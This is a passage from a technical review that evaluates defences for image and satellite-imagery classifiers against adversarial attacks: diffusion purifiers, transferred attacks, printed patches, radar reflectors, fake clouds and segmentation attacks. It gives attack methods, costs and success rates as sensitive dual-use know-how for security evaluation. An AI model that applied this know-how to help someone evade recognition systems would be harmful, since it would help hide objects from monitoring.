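| FlowPure, trained on PGD images | 96.00 | 96.00 | 92.23 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| FlowPure, with noise | 89.60 | 74.59 | 88.81 | 43.12 | 21.87 |

FlowPure without noise was the best purifier against an attacker who didn't know about it, but it was almost useless against one who did. ADBM trains its diffusion model on adversarial noise to make it more robust in white-box tests, but it did worse than DiffPure under DiffHammer.

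Some of the loss over ten runs occurs even without an attack. DiffPure led to at least one wrong label on 26% of the clean images. Its 17.70% should therefore be compared with the 73.69% of clean images labelled correctly in all ten runs, not with 89.99%.

The average score is the right measure if an agency classifies each image once and files the label. The worst of ten runs is better if an attacker can keep submitting the same image, or if software regularly reprocesses the archive and any one wrong label could do harm. The defender could take a vote over ten runs, but this would make a slow purifier ten times slower, and the attacker could target the vote instead.

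Collaert and colleagues accept that no purifier they tested offers meaningful protection against an attacker with full gradient access. They argue that researchers should pay more attention to attackers who have the classifier but don't know about the purifier, because many deployed classifiers have public weights. That description fits a casual attacker, but not an insider at an image archive or someone who guesses that a purifier is present and builds a substitute for it.

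### Newer defences and the choice of attack

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) examined how researchers had tested diffusion purifiers, recommended a more reliable test and proposed their own purifier. *Divide and Conquer*, which adds strong noise only to the pixels the classifier relies on most, follows their test settings. It uses 512 CIFAR-10 images, a budget of 8/255 and 20 random draws per step. Accuracy is in percent.

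| Defence | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack | BPDA with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven noise (*Divide and Conquer*) | 59.38 | 80.45 | 86.72 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 55.82 | 70.47 | 88.40 |
| Adversarially trained network | 65.93 | 63.38 | not run |

AutoAttack should normally do more damage than PGD alone. It did so against the adversarially trained network, but the uneven-noise purifier scored 21 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. The purifier leads adversarial training by 17 points under AutoAttack but trails it by more than six under PGD.

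PGD may not be the strongest attack either. The purifier chooses which pixels get strong noise by applying a hard threshold to the classifier's attention. An attacker who used BPDA to approximate the threshold's gradient might be able to steer the strong noise away from the pixels that carry the perturbation.

On ImageNet, the purifier scored 60.06% under PGD and 74.51% on clean images. The paper gives the budget as 8/255, but its figures for two adversarially trained networks match those Räber and colleagues list at 4/255, so that was probably the true budget. The attack also took only 20 steps, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10.

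Räber and colleagues criticise Lee and Kim for testing their purifier only with the attack that had beaten DiffPure. They ran their own attack on a version with nine denoising steps, which is a weaker defence but short enough for exact gradients, using 64 photographs that it had classified correctly. At 8/255, accuracy averaged 28.1% over the second half of a 100-step attack, and only 14.1% of the images kept the right label at every step. These figures are rough because each image accounts for 1.6 percentage points. Even this small attack took two days on two A100 data-centre chips.

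### Purifiers that invent realistic detail

*Keep It Real* is mainly about a kind of purifier that needs less computation, a neural network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Some compression models are designed only to match the original pixels. Others are also designed to produce realistic images, so they fill in plausible texture where compression has lost the real one. For example, a tree gets new leaves that look right but differ from those in the photograph.

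Räber and colleagues found that realistic reconstructions were consistently harder to attack. The clearest evidence comes from CRDR, a model with an adjustable realism setting, which they attacked on 5,000 ImageNet photographs using PGD with exact gradients. Accuracy is in percent.

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
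| No attack | 46.14 | 62.02 | 46.14 | 62.02 |
| 10 | 16.24 | 36.10 | 8.56 | 24.36 |
| 50 | 9.38 | 23.30 | 3.12 | 10.86 |
| 400 | 7.68 | 19.22 | 1.52 | 6.46 |

High realism did best in every comparison. Its lead comes partly from better accuracy on clean images, but it also kept a larger share of that accuracy under attack. After 400 attack steps at 4/255, it kept 31% of its clean accuracy, against 17% for low realism. CRDR takes 1.5 seconds for 100 images, while Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier takes over an hour.

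Realism still didn't make CRDR a strong defence. Most of the study's experiments used ten attack steps, which is too few, since accuracy at 4/255 nearly halved when the number of steps rose from ten to 400. At 8/255, hardly any protection remained.

The researchers argue that realism provides real robustness rather than just hiding the gradient. They found that realism made the loss around attacked images no more jagged. Another compression model, Hyperprior, does hide its gradient. At 4/255 it kept its full clean accuracy of about 79% under PGD, and replacing its gradients with random numbers made no difference. When the attacker trained a second network to imitate Hyperprior and used that network's gradients, accuracy fell to 0.98%.

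CRDR did not combine well with adversarial training. The team placed it in front of 11 leading robust classifiers, and it lowered the accuracy of every one, both on clean images and under attack. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure and adversarial training worked better together, but they tested this with AutoAttack, which was probably too weak against DiffPure.

### One broken purifier can expose others

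An attacker may not need to know which purifier is running. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker the ResNet-50 classifier and a simple diffusion purifier as a substitute for the real one. The substitute adds 150 steps' worth of noise and removes it in only three large steps. Their attack, PGDTransfer, runs ordinary PGD through the substitute and the classifier. It used 40 steps, five random draws per step and a perturbation budget of 4/255, and took 2.3 minutes per image.

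They tested the attacked images on eight other purifiers without further changes. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels for four of these purifiers, on 500 photographs that the classifier labelled correctly without a purifier. The BPDA attack treated the substitute as the identity function on the backward pass.

| Purifier in use | No attack | PGD on classifier alone | BPDA with EOT | PGDTransfer |
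|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 13.0 | 31.4 | 77.6 | 94.2 |
| JPEG | 10.6 | 19.4 | 54.2 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 4.8 | 6.0 | 15.8 | 63.6 |
| Uneven noise (*Divide and Conquer*) | 4.4 | 6.0 | 22.6 | 69.6 |

The identity function approximates the filter and JPEG well because they change an image only a little. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images, so the approximation fails. This helps them only against attackers who use BPDA, so a high score under BPDA, such as the 86.72% for uneven noise on CIFAR-10, is weak evidence of robustness.

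A better imitation of the purifier doesn't necessarily help the attacker. Räber and colleagues trained a network to reproduce a diffusion purifier's output and used the network's gradients for an attack at 8/255. The attack had no effect, probably because one fixed network can't reproduce such variable output. The three-step substitute succeeds because it is itself a diffusion purifier, with fewer steps.

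The study's headline average success rate of 80.4% includes the classifier with no purifier. The average is 79.5% for the eight purifiers and 72.6% for the five diffusion purifiers. Success depended heavily on which purifier the attacker used as a substitute. With a mean filter, only 7.4% of the attacked images fooled DiffPure. An attacker therefore has to break a strong purifier to threaten other strong ones.

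To explain the transfer, Wang and colleagues added random noise to an image, ran each purifier repeatedly and marked the pixels where its output still depended on the noise. The marked pixels overlapped for every pair of purifiers. A defender who switches at random between several purifiers may therefore gain little.

The result for uneven noise also casts doubt on its designers' own test. Their attack had full access to the purifier, yet on ImageNet it fooled the system on only about 19% of the images that the system normally got right. PGDTransfer, which had no access to the purifier, fooled it on 69.6%. As with thermometer encoding, this suggests that the designers' attack was too weak. But Wang and colleagues ran the purifier with about half as much noise as its designers had used on ImageNet, which may have made it easier to fool.

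Attacks transferred far less often between adversarially trained classifiers than between purifiers. At the same budget, PGD images made on one adversarially trained classifier fooled another 5.8% of the time on average. The comparison favours these classifiers because each was a different network, while the purifiers all protected the same fragile classifier.

### What carries over to satellite images

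All these results come from photographs. Neither UAD-RS nor Da and colleagues' purifier was tested against a comparable attack on overhead images. UAD-RS works like DiffPure and uses at most 120 steps, so DiffAttack's method of computing gradients should work on it too.

As a rough guess, DiffHammer would reduce UAD-RS's accuracy for ResNet-18 on UCM from 66.48% to about 30%. This assumes that UAD-RS would lose the same proportion of its accuracy as DiffPure did when the attacker went from being unaware of the purifier to using DiffHammer.

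Purification could work less well with small training sets. On CIFAR-100, the closer comparison here as it was for adversarial training, DiffPure lowered clean accuracy from 80.73% to 61.65%. Against the DiffHammer attack, no purifier that Collaert and colleagues tested averaged more than 16.06% accuracy, or more than 5.33% on the worst of ten runs.

Colour may be a further weakness. Nie and colleagues warn that diffusion models are sensitive to colour and that DiffPure cannot repair colour-related damage. Haze and the seasons constantly change the colours in overhead images, and an attacker could imitate those changes.

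The shortage of public purifiers for satellite images might offer some protection, since an attacker has fewer substitutes to choose from. It might also make the purifiers less alike. *Divide and Conquer* used a public diffusion model for ImageNet. If several purifiers in the transfer study used that same model, shared weights would explain part of their shared weakness. Agencies that train their own purifiers on private imagery would not have that problem.

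However, this protection is probably weak, because UCM and AID are public and an attacker could train a substitute purifier on them. The substitute may not need training on the same kind of images, since Yu and colleagues' purifier worked fairly well on AID after training only on UCM. None of these studies tested whether attacks transfer between satellite purifiers.

Attacking a purifier also takes more computing time for the people testing it than for a real attacker, because testers attack a whole set of images, while an attacker who wants to hide one airfield may need only one tile. With exact gradients, at the 16 images per chip per day that Räber and colleagues managed, attacking UCM's 1,050 test images would take one chip about 66 days. With a short substitute like the one in PGDTransfer, at 2.3 minutes per image, the same test would take about 40 hours, which is within reach of most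 research groups.

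## Which defences work against patches, reflectors and clouds?

Most of the defences described so far assume a faint change spread over the whole image. An attacker on the ground is more likely to use an adversarial patch, a visible pattern in any printable colours that covers a small part of the scene. Against radar, the attacker can set out metal reflectors. Someone who can edit the image file can add a natural-looking disturbance such as cloud.

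A strong local pattern, such as the earlier 10 by 10 square, falls far outside both the 8/255 limit of adversarial training and the radius that smoothing can certify. Random resizing and shifting hardly help, because attackers usually design patches with expectation over transformation (EOT) to work at many sizes, positions and angles. Diffusion purifiers also struggle, because noise of 41 brightness levels masks a change of 8 levels, but large blocks of colour that differ by 200 levels mostly remain visible.

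Clouds are also difficult to defend against because the satellite images used to train a purifier probably include many real clouds, so the purifier may well leave an artificial one in place.

Unlike faint noise, a patch confines the whole attack to one spot, so a defender who finds that spot can cover it up.

### From the screen to the car roof

The first printed patches photographed from above date from 2021. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tried to hide cars from YOLOv3, a widely used object detector. They designed each patch P, with full access to the detector, by minimising

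L(P) = highest objectness score + 0.01 · NPS(P) + 2.5 · TV(P)

The objectness score is the detector's confidence that a box contains an object. The non-printability score (NPS) measures how far the patch's colours are from ones a printer can produce. Total variation (TV) measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, so minimising it makes the pattern smoother. During the search, the program randomly rescaled and rotated the patch and changed its brightness and contrast.

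One design was a 1.19 by 0.84 metre sheet for the car's roof, and the other was three 3.2-metre strips laid on the ground around the car. The team photographed a street from a tenth-floor balcony, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The table shows how much each pattern lowered the objectness score. The digital and printed figures use slightly different averages, so they are only roughly comparable.

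| Place and design | Random pattern, digital | Optimised patch, digital | Optimised patch, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, on the roof | 29% | 71% | 66% to 80% |
| Street, around the car | 22% | 81% | 25% to 57% |
| Car park, on the roof | 51% | 88% | 25% to 79% |

Printing did not weaken the roof patch in the street, but the strips lost much of their effect. The car-park results are hard to interpret because the tests did not include a printed random pattern. Two of the three cars there lost 25% and 49% of their score, no more than a random pattern removed in digital tests, so covering part of the roof with any pattern may explain those losses.

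Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital part of this work. An optimised roof patch reduced mean average precision (mAP), a detection score that falls when the detector misses objects or draws false boxes, from 56.2% to 6.0%. A random pattern reduced it to 20.0%, so nearly three-quarters of the drop required no optimisation. Their physical results are Du and colleagues' 2021 measurements, so the study adds no new evidence about printed patches.

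Simulating rain, fog and snow while designing the patch didn't strengthen its effect on the objectness score, but patches designed this way lowered mAP more in all six of Woo and Lee's comparisons. Both studies nevertheless conclude that simulating weather doesn't make the patch stronger.

### Printable decals seen from above

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured what the attacker gives up at each stage. They printed a chart of 216 colours and scanned it to see which ones their printer could produce. The printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than those requested. They then designed two-metre-wide decals using only the printable colours and tested them on computer-generated aerial images of vehicles.

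Against SegFormer-B0, a segmentation model the attacker had full access to, the success rates on 24 nearly vertical views were:

- 100% for a separate patch designed for each image, with any colours
- 58.3% for one patch that had to work on every vehicle, with any colours
- 41.7% for one printable decal that had to work on every vehicle

Using one pattern for all vehicles and views therefore reduced the attack's success more than making it printable did. Over the full test set, which included slanted views, the printable decal succeeded 12.7% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a plain grey square of the same size.

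Height mattered even more. The next table gives the printable decal's success rate in nearly vertical views. The widths are approximate and are calculated from the simulated camera's focal length.

| Height | Width of the decal in the image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19 to 30 m | 58 pixels | 69.1% |
| 30 to 40 m | 41 pixels | 18.2% |
| 40 to 50 m | 32 pixels | 6.7% |
| 50 to 63 m | 25 pixels | 3.6% |

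In a satellite image with 0.3-metre pixels, the same decal would be less than seven pixels wide. None of these studies included a satellite photograph of a patch, but the trend suggests that a pattern on a car roof would have very little effect at that distance. Aircraft, buildings and open ground have room for larger patterns.

Shrestha and colleagues tested the optimised decals on four object detectors and found them barely more effective than unoptimised decals of the same size. The optimised decals made each detector miss at most an extra 2.6% of vehicles. This suggests that studies without such a comparison may overstate how well patches work on detectors.

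Shrestha and colleagues also put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that matched the simulated heights. None of 21 attacks succeeded, which puts the true success rate below 13.3% with 95% confidence. That doesn't rule out the 12.1% they expected from simulation, because at that rate all 21 attacks would fail about 7% of the time. They cite an earlier printed-patch study by Hartnett and others, which concluded that the real threat may be lower than previous work had suggested.

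### Passing robustness from one network to another

PGD training helps against patches even though it uses changes spread over the whole image, but it is slow and the defender has to repeat it for every new dataset. In *MTFM* (multi-teacher feature matching), Rogannagari and Islam (2025) try to do the slow part once and pass on the result.

1. Train two large networks, the teachers, on a big source dataset. One gets ordinary training and the other gets ten-step PGD training. The source is either EuroSAT, with 27,000 satellite images in ten classes, or PatternNet, with over 30,000 aerial images in 38.
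2. Take a new network, the student, and run images from the target dataset, UCM or AID, through all three networks.
3. Collect each network's features from just before its final layer. Small extra networks convert them to lists of the same length, so a student with 512 features can learn from a teacher with 2,048.
4. Adjust the student so that it labels the images correctly and its features point in the same direction as the teachers' features.

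The student can't simply copy the teachers' labels, because the source and target datasets have different classes. The loss is

L = 0.2 · L_CE + λ_nat · (1 − cos(s, t_nat)) + λ_adv · (1 − cos(s, t_adv))

L_CE is the ordinary classification loss, s is the student's features, and t_nat and t_adv are the features of the ordinary and robust teachers. The cosine is 1 when two lists of features point the same way, and the mismatch is 1 minus the cosine. Each weight λ is that teacher's share of the total mismatch. For instance, if the cosine is 0.9 for the ordinary teacher and 0.7 for the robust one, the mismatches are 0.1 and 0.3, and the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. The student then learns mostly from the robust teacher until the two mismatches are equal.

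The attack used patches of three sizes, each designed to make the network output one chosen class wherever the patch appeared. The table gives accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50 on AID. "Fine-tuned" means the defender took a ResNet-50 PGD-trained on the source dataset and continued training it on AID. The last column gives the time for one pass through the training data.

| Training | Clean | 32-pixel patch | 48-pixel patch | 64-pixel patch | Seconds per pass |
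|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 91.73 | 24.78 | 10.44 | 3.97 | 50 |
| PGD training on AID | 84.87 | 69.20 | 58.50 | 45.93 | 314 |
| Fine-tuned from PatternNet | 78.07 | 73.05 | 72.56 | 69.33 | 39 |
| MTFM from PatternNet | 88.23 | 82.06 | 77.17 | 76.97 | 81 |
| Fine-tuned from EuroSAT | 88.00 | 85.31 | 83.77 | 81.52 | 53 |
| MTFM from EuroSAT | 90.01 | 83.81 | 78.44 | 76.66 | 79 |

Against the largest patch, MTFM raised accuracy from 4.0% to 77.0% and lowered clean accuracy by only 3.5 points. PGD training on AID itself reached 45.9% and lowered clean accuracy by nearly seven points. But with EuroSAT as the source, plain fine-tuning did better than MTFM against every patch, took less time and needed only one teacher. Fine-tuning was also slightly more accurate on UCM with PatternNet as the source, reaching 82.83% against the largest patch, compared with 81.83% for MTFM. The benefit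 seems to come mainly from starting with a robust network, and it isn't clear how much the second teacher adds.

MTFM's training times exclude the time needed to train its two teacher networks. Training the two teachers on PatternNet took about 2,840 seconds per pass together. On AID, MTFM saves about 233 seconds per pass compared with PGD training. If every network trains for ten passes, the defender has to reuse the teachers on about a dozen datasets of AID's size before MTFM saves any time overall.

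A more serious problem is that Rogannagari and Islam made the patches using the undefended network, which they describe as a grey-box attack. The 4.0% therefore comes from a white-box attack and the 77.0% from a weaker transfer attack. Some of the gap would probably appear even if the second network had no defence. A fair comparison would include an undefended network pretrained on PatternNet.

The results suggest that the attack was poorly suited to the defended networks, because an attack designed for them should do more damage with a larger patch. A 64-pixel patch covers 78% more area than a 48-pixel one, but with the larger patch, the accuracy of MTFM from PatternNet was only 0.2 points lower on AID and slightly higher on UCM. A smaller PGD-trained network, ResNet-18, scored 50.41% on AID with the 48-pixel patch and 61.34% with the 64-pixel one.

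An adaptive test would be easy to run because the trained student is an ordinary network with usable gradients, so an attacker could design the patch directly on it. Until someone runs this test, MTFM's results show protection only against patches designed on a different network, which is a realistic threat but not the hardest one.

### Finding the patch

A defender can also leave the network unchanged and look for the patch. The simplest approach is to train a detector on images with and without patches, but it may learn to recognise only the patches it trained on. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested this with ten patches on everyday photographs. Their best detector was about 99% accurate on patches it had trained on. When they trained detectors on one patch and tested them on the other nine, the best average accuracy was 77% on one set of photographs and 80% on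 another. Guessing would score 50% if half the images had patches.

Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, look for the effect of a patch inside the network. Patches tend to cause strong activity in one area of a network's first layer. Earlier detectors marked every location where activity exceeded a threshold and looked for areas dense with marks, but the best threshold varied between datasets, and an attacker could design a patch that kept activity just below it.

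SpaNN uses 20 thresholds, from zero to 95% of the highest activity in the image. At each one, it marks the locations above the threshold and groups neighbouring marks into clusters. It then records four numbers:

- how many locations it marked
- how many clusters they form
- the average distance between points within a cluster
- how much that distance varies between clusters

A small network classifies the image as patched or clean based on how these 80 numbers change as the threshold rises. Activity is more even in a clean image, so the clusters change differently.

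The patch detector was 96.7% accurate on ImageNet. On photographs of people from the INRIA dataset, it was 90.2% accurate, counting only single patches that had fooled the object detector. Its accuracy rose to 95.1% with two patches on each person. Several older detectors got worse with more patches because their designers had assumed there would be only one.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, which minimised

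(1 − γ) · (loss for hiding the person) + γ · (SpaNN's score)

They tried seven values of γ, with five patches for each. As γ increased, the patches became harder to detect, but their ability to hide people fell even faster. This is better evidence than most patch defences have. However, thresholding and counting clusters have no usable gradient, and the description of the attack includes no smooth replacement for them, such as BPDA would use. The attack may therefore have had poor gradients to follow. The experiment also covered only single patches on one dataset.

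All the test images were ordinary photographs, many of them taken at ground level, and patches could be harder to detect in overhead images. A patch that covers 20% of a person in a photograph affects many locations in the first layer, while a patch on a car 30 pixels long affects only a few. SpaNN ignores groups of fewer than four locations, so it could miss the patch on the car. Metal roofs and rows of parked cars might also produce dense clusters and cause false alarms.

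Defences that locate patches by their sharp, fine detail may also struggle with decals designed for printing and viewing from a height, which have little such detail. Shrestha and colleagues suggest this difficulty but did not test it, and they evaluated no defences.

### Masking with a guarantee

PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang and others proposed in 2022, doesn't need to find the patch. It covers parts of the image with blank squares, or masks, and checks whether the label changes. The defender first assumes a maximum patch size and chooses a set of masks such that at least one will completely cover any patch of that size, wherever it is. The procedure is then:

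1. Classify the image with each mask in turn. If every result is the same, output that label.
2. If the results differ, take each mask that gave a minority label and add a second mask, trying every mask in the set.
3. If all the results with a second mask agree with that minority label, output it.
4. If no minority label passes, output the majority label.

Suppose the image shows an airport and a patch makes the classifier output "farmland". Most single masks leave the patch visible, so the classifier still outputs "farmland". With the one mask that covers the patch, it outputs "airport". The patch stays covered wherever a second mask is added, so the label is "airport" for every second mask, and the system returns "airport" as its final answer.

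If the patch fools the model under only a few of the first masks, "farmland" is the minority label. One of the second masks will cover the patch and change the result to "airport", so "farmland" fails the check and the system outputs the majority label.

If the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks, no patch of the assumed size can change PatchCleanser's label. The defender can check this condition on labelled test images. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker designs the patch, so it holds against adaptive attackers too. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean photographs correctly and guaranteed the right label for 62.1% of all the photographs against a square patch covering 2% of the image, about the size of the smallest patch in the MTFM study.

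The guarantee fails if the patch is larger than the defender assumed, or if there are several patches too far apart for one mask to cover. Larger masks can cover a larger patch but hide more of the scene. The method also takes more computing time. With 36 masks, a satellite scene of 1,500 tiles needs at least 54,000 runs of the classifier instead of 1,500.

Masking should work well on overhead scenes with much the same texture throughout, such as farmland or a housing estate, because covering two squares still leaves plenty of evidence for classifying the scene. But a mask might completely hide a tennis court or a single storage tank. Object detection is harder still, because a mask large enough to cover a patch on a car's roof also covers most of the car.

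A defence can avoid this by restoring the object rather than just hiding the patch. Shrestha and colleagues mention a defence for drones by Pathak and others, which treats the patch as an obstruction and tries to reconstruct what lies beneath. It doesn't train on adversarial patches, and its designers report that it greatly reduced the attack's success in digital and physical tests. Like any purifier, it should be judged mainly by whether it still works against a patch designed to defeat the reconstruction step.

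### Radar reflectors

A corner reflector consists of three metal plates at right angles, which send a radar wave back towards its source, so it appears as a bright spot in the image. Ye and colleagues tested their Bayesian detector on an attack in which three of these spots reduced one classifier's accuracy from 97.3% to 8.0%.

The On-Target Scatterer Attack (OTSA) uses the classifier's gradient to choose the position, shape, size and brightness of each spot it adds. A penalty keeps the spots on the vehicle and out of the background and shadow. This makes the attack easier to carry out than one that can change any pixel, but the attacker still adds the spots to finished images by computer.

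A real reflector's brightness depends on the direction it faces, and most earlier attacks assume that the attacker knows exactly where the satellite will be. By June 2025, ICEYE and Capella Space together operated 55 radar satellites, so an attacker may not know which one will take the next image.

*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Its program simulates the echo from each reflector at many viewing angles and runs it through the same processing that turns real echoes into an image. It then looks for one arrangement of reflectors that works well on average across the angles. This is the same idea as EOT, with viewing angles in place of a defence's random choices. With four reflectors and full access to AConvNet, a small network built for radar images, the attack fooled it 69.1% of the time.

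Lemeire and colleagues note that nobody has yet physically demonstrated such an attack on a radar imaging system. But metal reflectors are cheap and simple to set out, and they don't need to be inconspicuous in the image because people find radar images hard to read.

Researchers have tested two of the radar defences described earlier, Ye and colleagues' detector and Brignac and colleagues' synthetic views, against reflectors, but only with attacks that were not designed to get around them. The synthetic views could be especially vulnerable to a search like the one in SAIPAS, which already looks for reflectors that work from many angles. For the same reason, a second real image from another direction would help less against such a search than against earlier attacks.

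### Clouds that hide an attack

The 2024 study *Defense Against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection* deals with models that pick out the most noticeable objects in a scene. Its attack jointly adjusts the image's exposure and a pattern added to it, while keeping the result close to a picture with real cloud, so an analyst who sees the hazy image has little reason to suspect tampering.

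The study's defence, DefenseNet, is a network that processes each image before it reaches the detector. It trains on attacked images and requires no changes to the detector. The abstract reports promising results against adversarial clouds and other attacks on EORSSD, a public set of overhead images, but doesn't mention an adaptive attack.

No filter can fully defend against thick cloud, because the cloud hides the ground and a network that fills in the gap produces only an estimate. A radar image of the same place, or a weather record showing whether the sky was clear, is more reliable.

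### Clouds that aren't there

Some satellites run a cloud detector on board and send down only the clear images, to save bandwidth. In *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* (2021), Andrew Du and others designed a pattern that makes such a detector classify a cloudless scene as cloudy. The satellite would then discard the image, so an attacker could keep anyone on the ground from seeing the scene without hiding anything in it.

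The attack exploits the detector's use of infrared bands as well as visible light. The pattern can imitate cloud in the bands that matter most to the detector while blending into its surroundings in visible light. The researchers also looked at ways to reduce the risk.

Some sensors have a band near 1.38 micrometres that can help defend against patterns painted on the ground. Water vapour absorbs nearly all the light coming up from low ground in this band, but high cloud still reflects strongly. A painted pattern therefore can't imitate high cloud there, although it could still pass for low cloud. A detector that labels each pixel separately should also be harder to fool than one that gives the whole image a single label, because a small pattern would have to change the labels of a large area around it.

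Operators can also check the images a satellite rejects by having it send down small previews of a random sample, which uses little bandwidth. If 5% of rejected images get a preview, a site that the attacker hides on every pass has about a 64% chance of appearing in at least one preview within 20 passes.

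## Do the defences work for segmentation, change detection and vision-language models?

Most tests so far used models that give each image one label. Many remote-sensing systems instead produce outputs such as a land-cover map, a map of what changed between two dates, or an answer in words. Several defences depend on a single label. A detector that rejects a whole image throws away a map that may be wrong only around one building. Randomised smoothing and PatchCleanser compare the labels from repeated runs, but a model that writes captions may word the same answer differently each time, so someone has to sort its answers into categories before counting votes. A purifier can preserve the right scene label and still move the edge of a field.

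### Segmentation

To ruin a land-cover map, an attacker has to change thousands of labels with one perturbation. Ordinary PGD does this inefficiently because it raises the average loss over all pixels, and the pixels that are already wrong have the most influence on the gradient. If a pixel's true class has probability p, the gradient of its loss with respect to that class's raw score has size 1 − p. This is 0.4 for a pixel that is still correct at p = 0.6, and 0.99 for one that is already wrong at p = 0.01.

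An attack called segPGD weights the two groups separately:

L = (1 − λ) · (loss on correct pixels) + λ · (loss on wrong pixels)

With λ = 0.2, the strengths become 0.32 and 0.20, so the attack concentrates on pixels it has not yet changed. A defence tested only with plain PGD may therefore look better than it is.

In *A Gradual Adversarial Training Method for Semantic Segmentation*, Zan and colleagues (2024) test a defence for optical and radar images against segPGD and three other attacks. They first train a network on clean images. In each later round, they attack the images with FGSM and train on a blend of 60% clean image and 40% attacked image. They describe the blends as intermediate steps that let the network adapt gradually.

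The algebra gives a simpler description. If the attacked image is x + δ, the blend is

0.6 · x + 0.4 · (x + δ) = x + 0.4 · δ

This is the clean image with a perturbation 40% as large, so gradual adversarial training is close to ordinary FGSM adversarial training with a smaller budget.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the defence gained under attack. The attack budget was 0.01 of the brightness range for radar images and 5/255 for optical images. DAG is an attack that continues until the model misclassifies a set share of pixels.

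| Attack | Radar, over no defence | Radar, over standard training | Optical, over no defence | Optical, over standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 7.19 | 0.82 | 1.01 | 4.94 |
| DAG | 1.15 | 4.23 | 4.07 | 9.23 |
| PGD | 5.49 | 0.61 | 7.96 | 5.45 |
| segPGD | 4.73 | 0.50 | 8.89 | 12.13 |

Accuracy on clean images also rose slightly, from 95.7% to 97.54% for radar and from 75.6% to 77.03% for optical images.

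The comparison with "standard" adversarial training is unfair because that baseline attacks a finished network once and retrains on the stored images, while gradual training makes new adversarial images as the weights change. This difference could account for much of gradual training's lead. On the optical images, the baseline network did worse than a network with no defence under every attack except PGD, and Zan and colleagues suspect overfitting.

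The radar scores may also be too high. All the data came from one image of San Francisco with about 2.5 million pixels, but the 446 tiles cut from it total 29 million, so they must overlap heavily. The tiles were split randomly between training and testing, so much of the same ground probably appears in both.

The paper does not make clear whether the test was adaptive. It says the attacks were run on "the same model", which may mean that the team made the adversarial images on one network and reused them against all three.

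More recent research has focused on better attacks to train with. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, first perturb the pixels whose labels the network is least sure of, then spread the perturbation to those it is surer of. This disrupts the context that pixels provide for each other. They report that this makes the attack stronger and that training on it makes the network more robust. The transfer attack in *FSPGD* (2025), which targets a network's internal features, did more damage to adversarially trained segmentation models than the other attacks it was compared with. Training on the images it produced also improved robustness to unfamiliar attacks.

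For land-cover maps made from paired optical and radar images, *CAGMC-Defence* (2025) attacks both images during training. The network's early layers process the images separately, so that a perturbation in one can't spread to the other there. It then gives more weight to whichever image looks more reliable at each location. The network scored 85.74% under a white-box momentum attack with a budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels. This is a high score for such a large budget, but the network trained on all three attacks named in the abstract.

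This test was adaptive in the basic sense, as was the mild FGSM test on roofs by Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues. The UAD-RS purifier restored much of the lost accuracy on two segmentation datasets, but only against attackers who ignored the purifier.

### Change detection

Semantic change detection compares two images of the same place and maps how the land cover changed, for instance from farmland to buildings. A model typically estimates the land cover at each date and, separately, which pixels changed. It then combines these into two maps, which show each changed pixel's class before and after the change and zero everywhere else. An attacker can alter either image or both, and target any of these outputs.

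Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, tested six models on four datasets, with pixels from 10 centimetres to 30 metres wide. Their main attack was ten-step PGD with a budget of 2/255 for each image. They scored the final maps with a measure that counts a changed pixel as correct only if both its change status and its class are right. The attack lowered this score from 62–76 to 8–11, while random noise within the same budget lowered it by at most 0.05%.

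The next table shows the results for ChangeMamba, which had the best clean score, when the attacker could alter both images. The figures are percentage losses relative to the clean score.

| What the attack aimed at | Loss in the changed/unchanged map | Loss in the final maps |
|---|---|---|
| Land cover at both dates | 46.5% | 72.0% |
| Changed or unchanged | 79.7% | 83.5% |
| Final maps | 27.7% | 89.7% |
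| All of these together | 55.2% | 82.7% |

Testing only the changed/unchanged map in the third row would show a moderate loss, although the final maps were nearly useless. The attacked models still found many of the changed places but gave them the wrong classes. On three of the four datasets, at least 95% of the real changes they detected had a wrong class before or after the change. Adding more goals to the attack made it weaker, as with the overcomplicated adaptive attacks that Tramèr and colleagues criticised.

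An attacker needs access to only one of the two images. The table below compares ChangeMamba with FoBa, the model that single-image attacks harmed most overall.

| Image altered | ChangeMamba, loss in "before" map | ChangeMamba, loss in "after" map | FoBa, loss in "before" map | FoBa, loss in "after" map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier only | 90.2% | 31.9% | 86.8% | 59.2% |
| Later only | 27.4% | 89.4% | 57.8% | 82.3% |
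| Both | 90.1% | 89.3% | 86.6% | 83.9% |

FoBa's score for the earlier date fell by more than half when the attack altered only the later image. An agency that compares new images with a secure archive can therefore still get wrong labels for the archived date. Yu and colleagues also cite a physical attack on building-change detectors that alters only the later scene, which is more realistic for an attacker on the ground.

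Perturbations made on one model lowered the other models' scores by only 4.4% on average. The largest drop, 26.6%, occurred when perturbations were transferred between two models that share an image encoder. These results don't show that keeping a model secret protects it, because the attack used plain PGD with a small perturbation budget and none of the methods that improve transfer.

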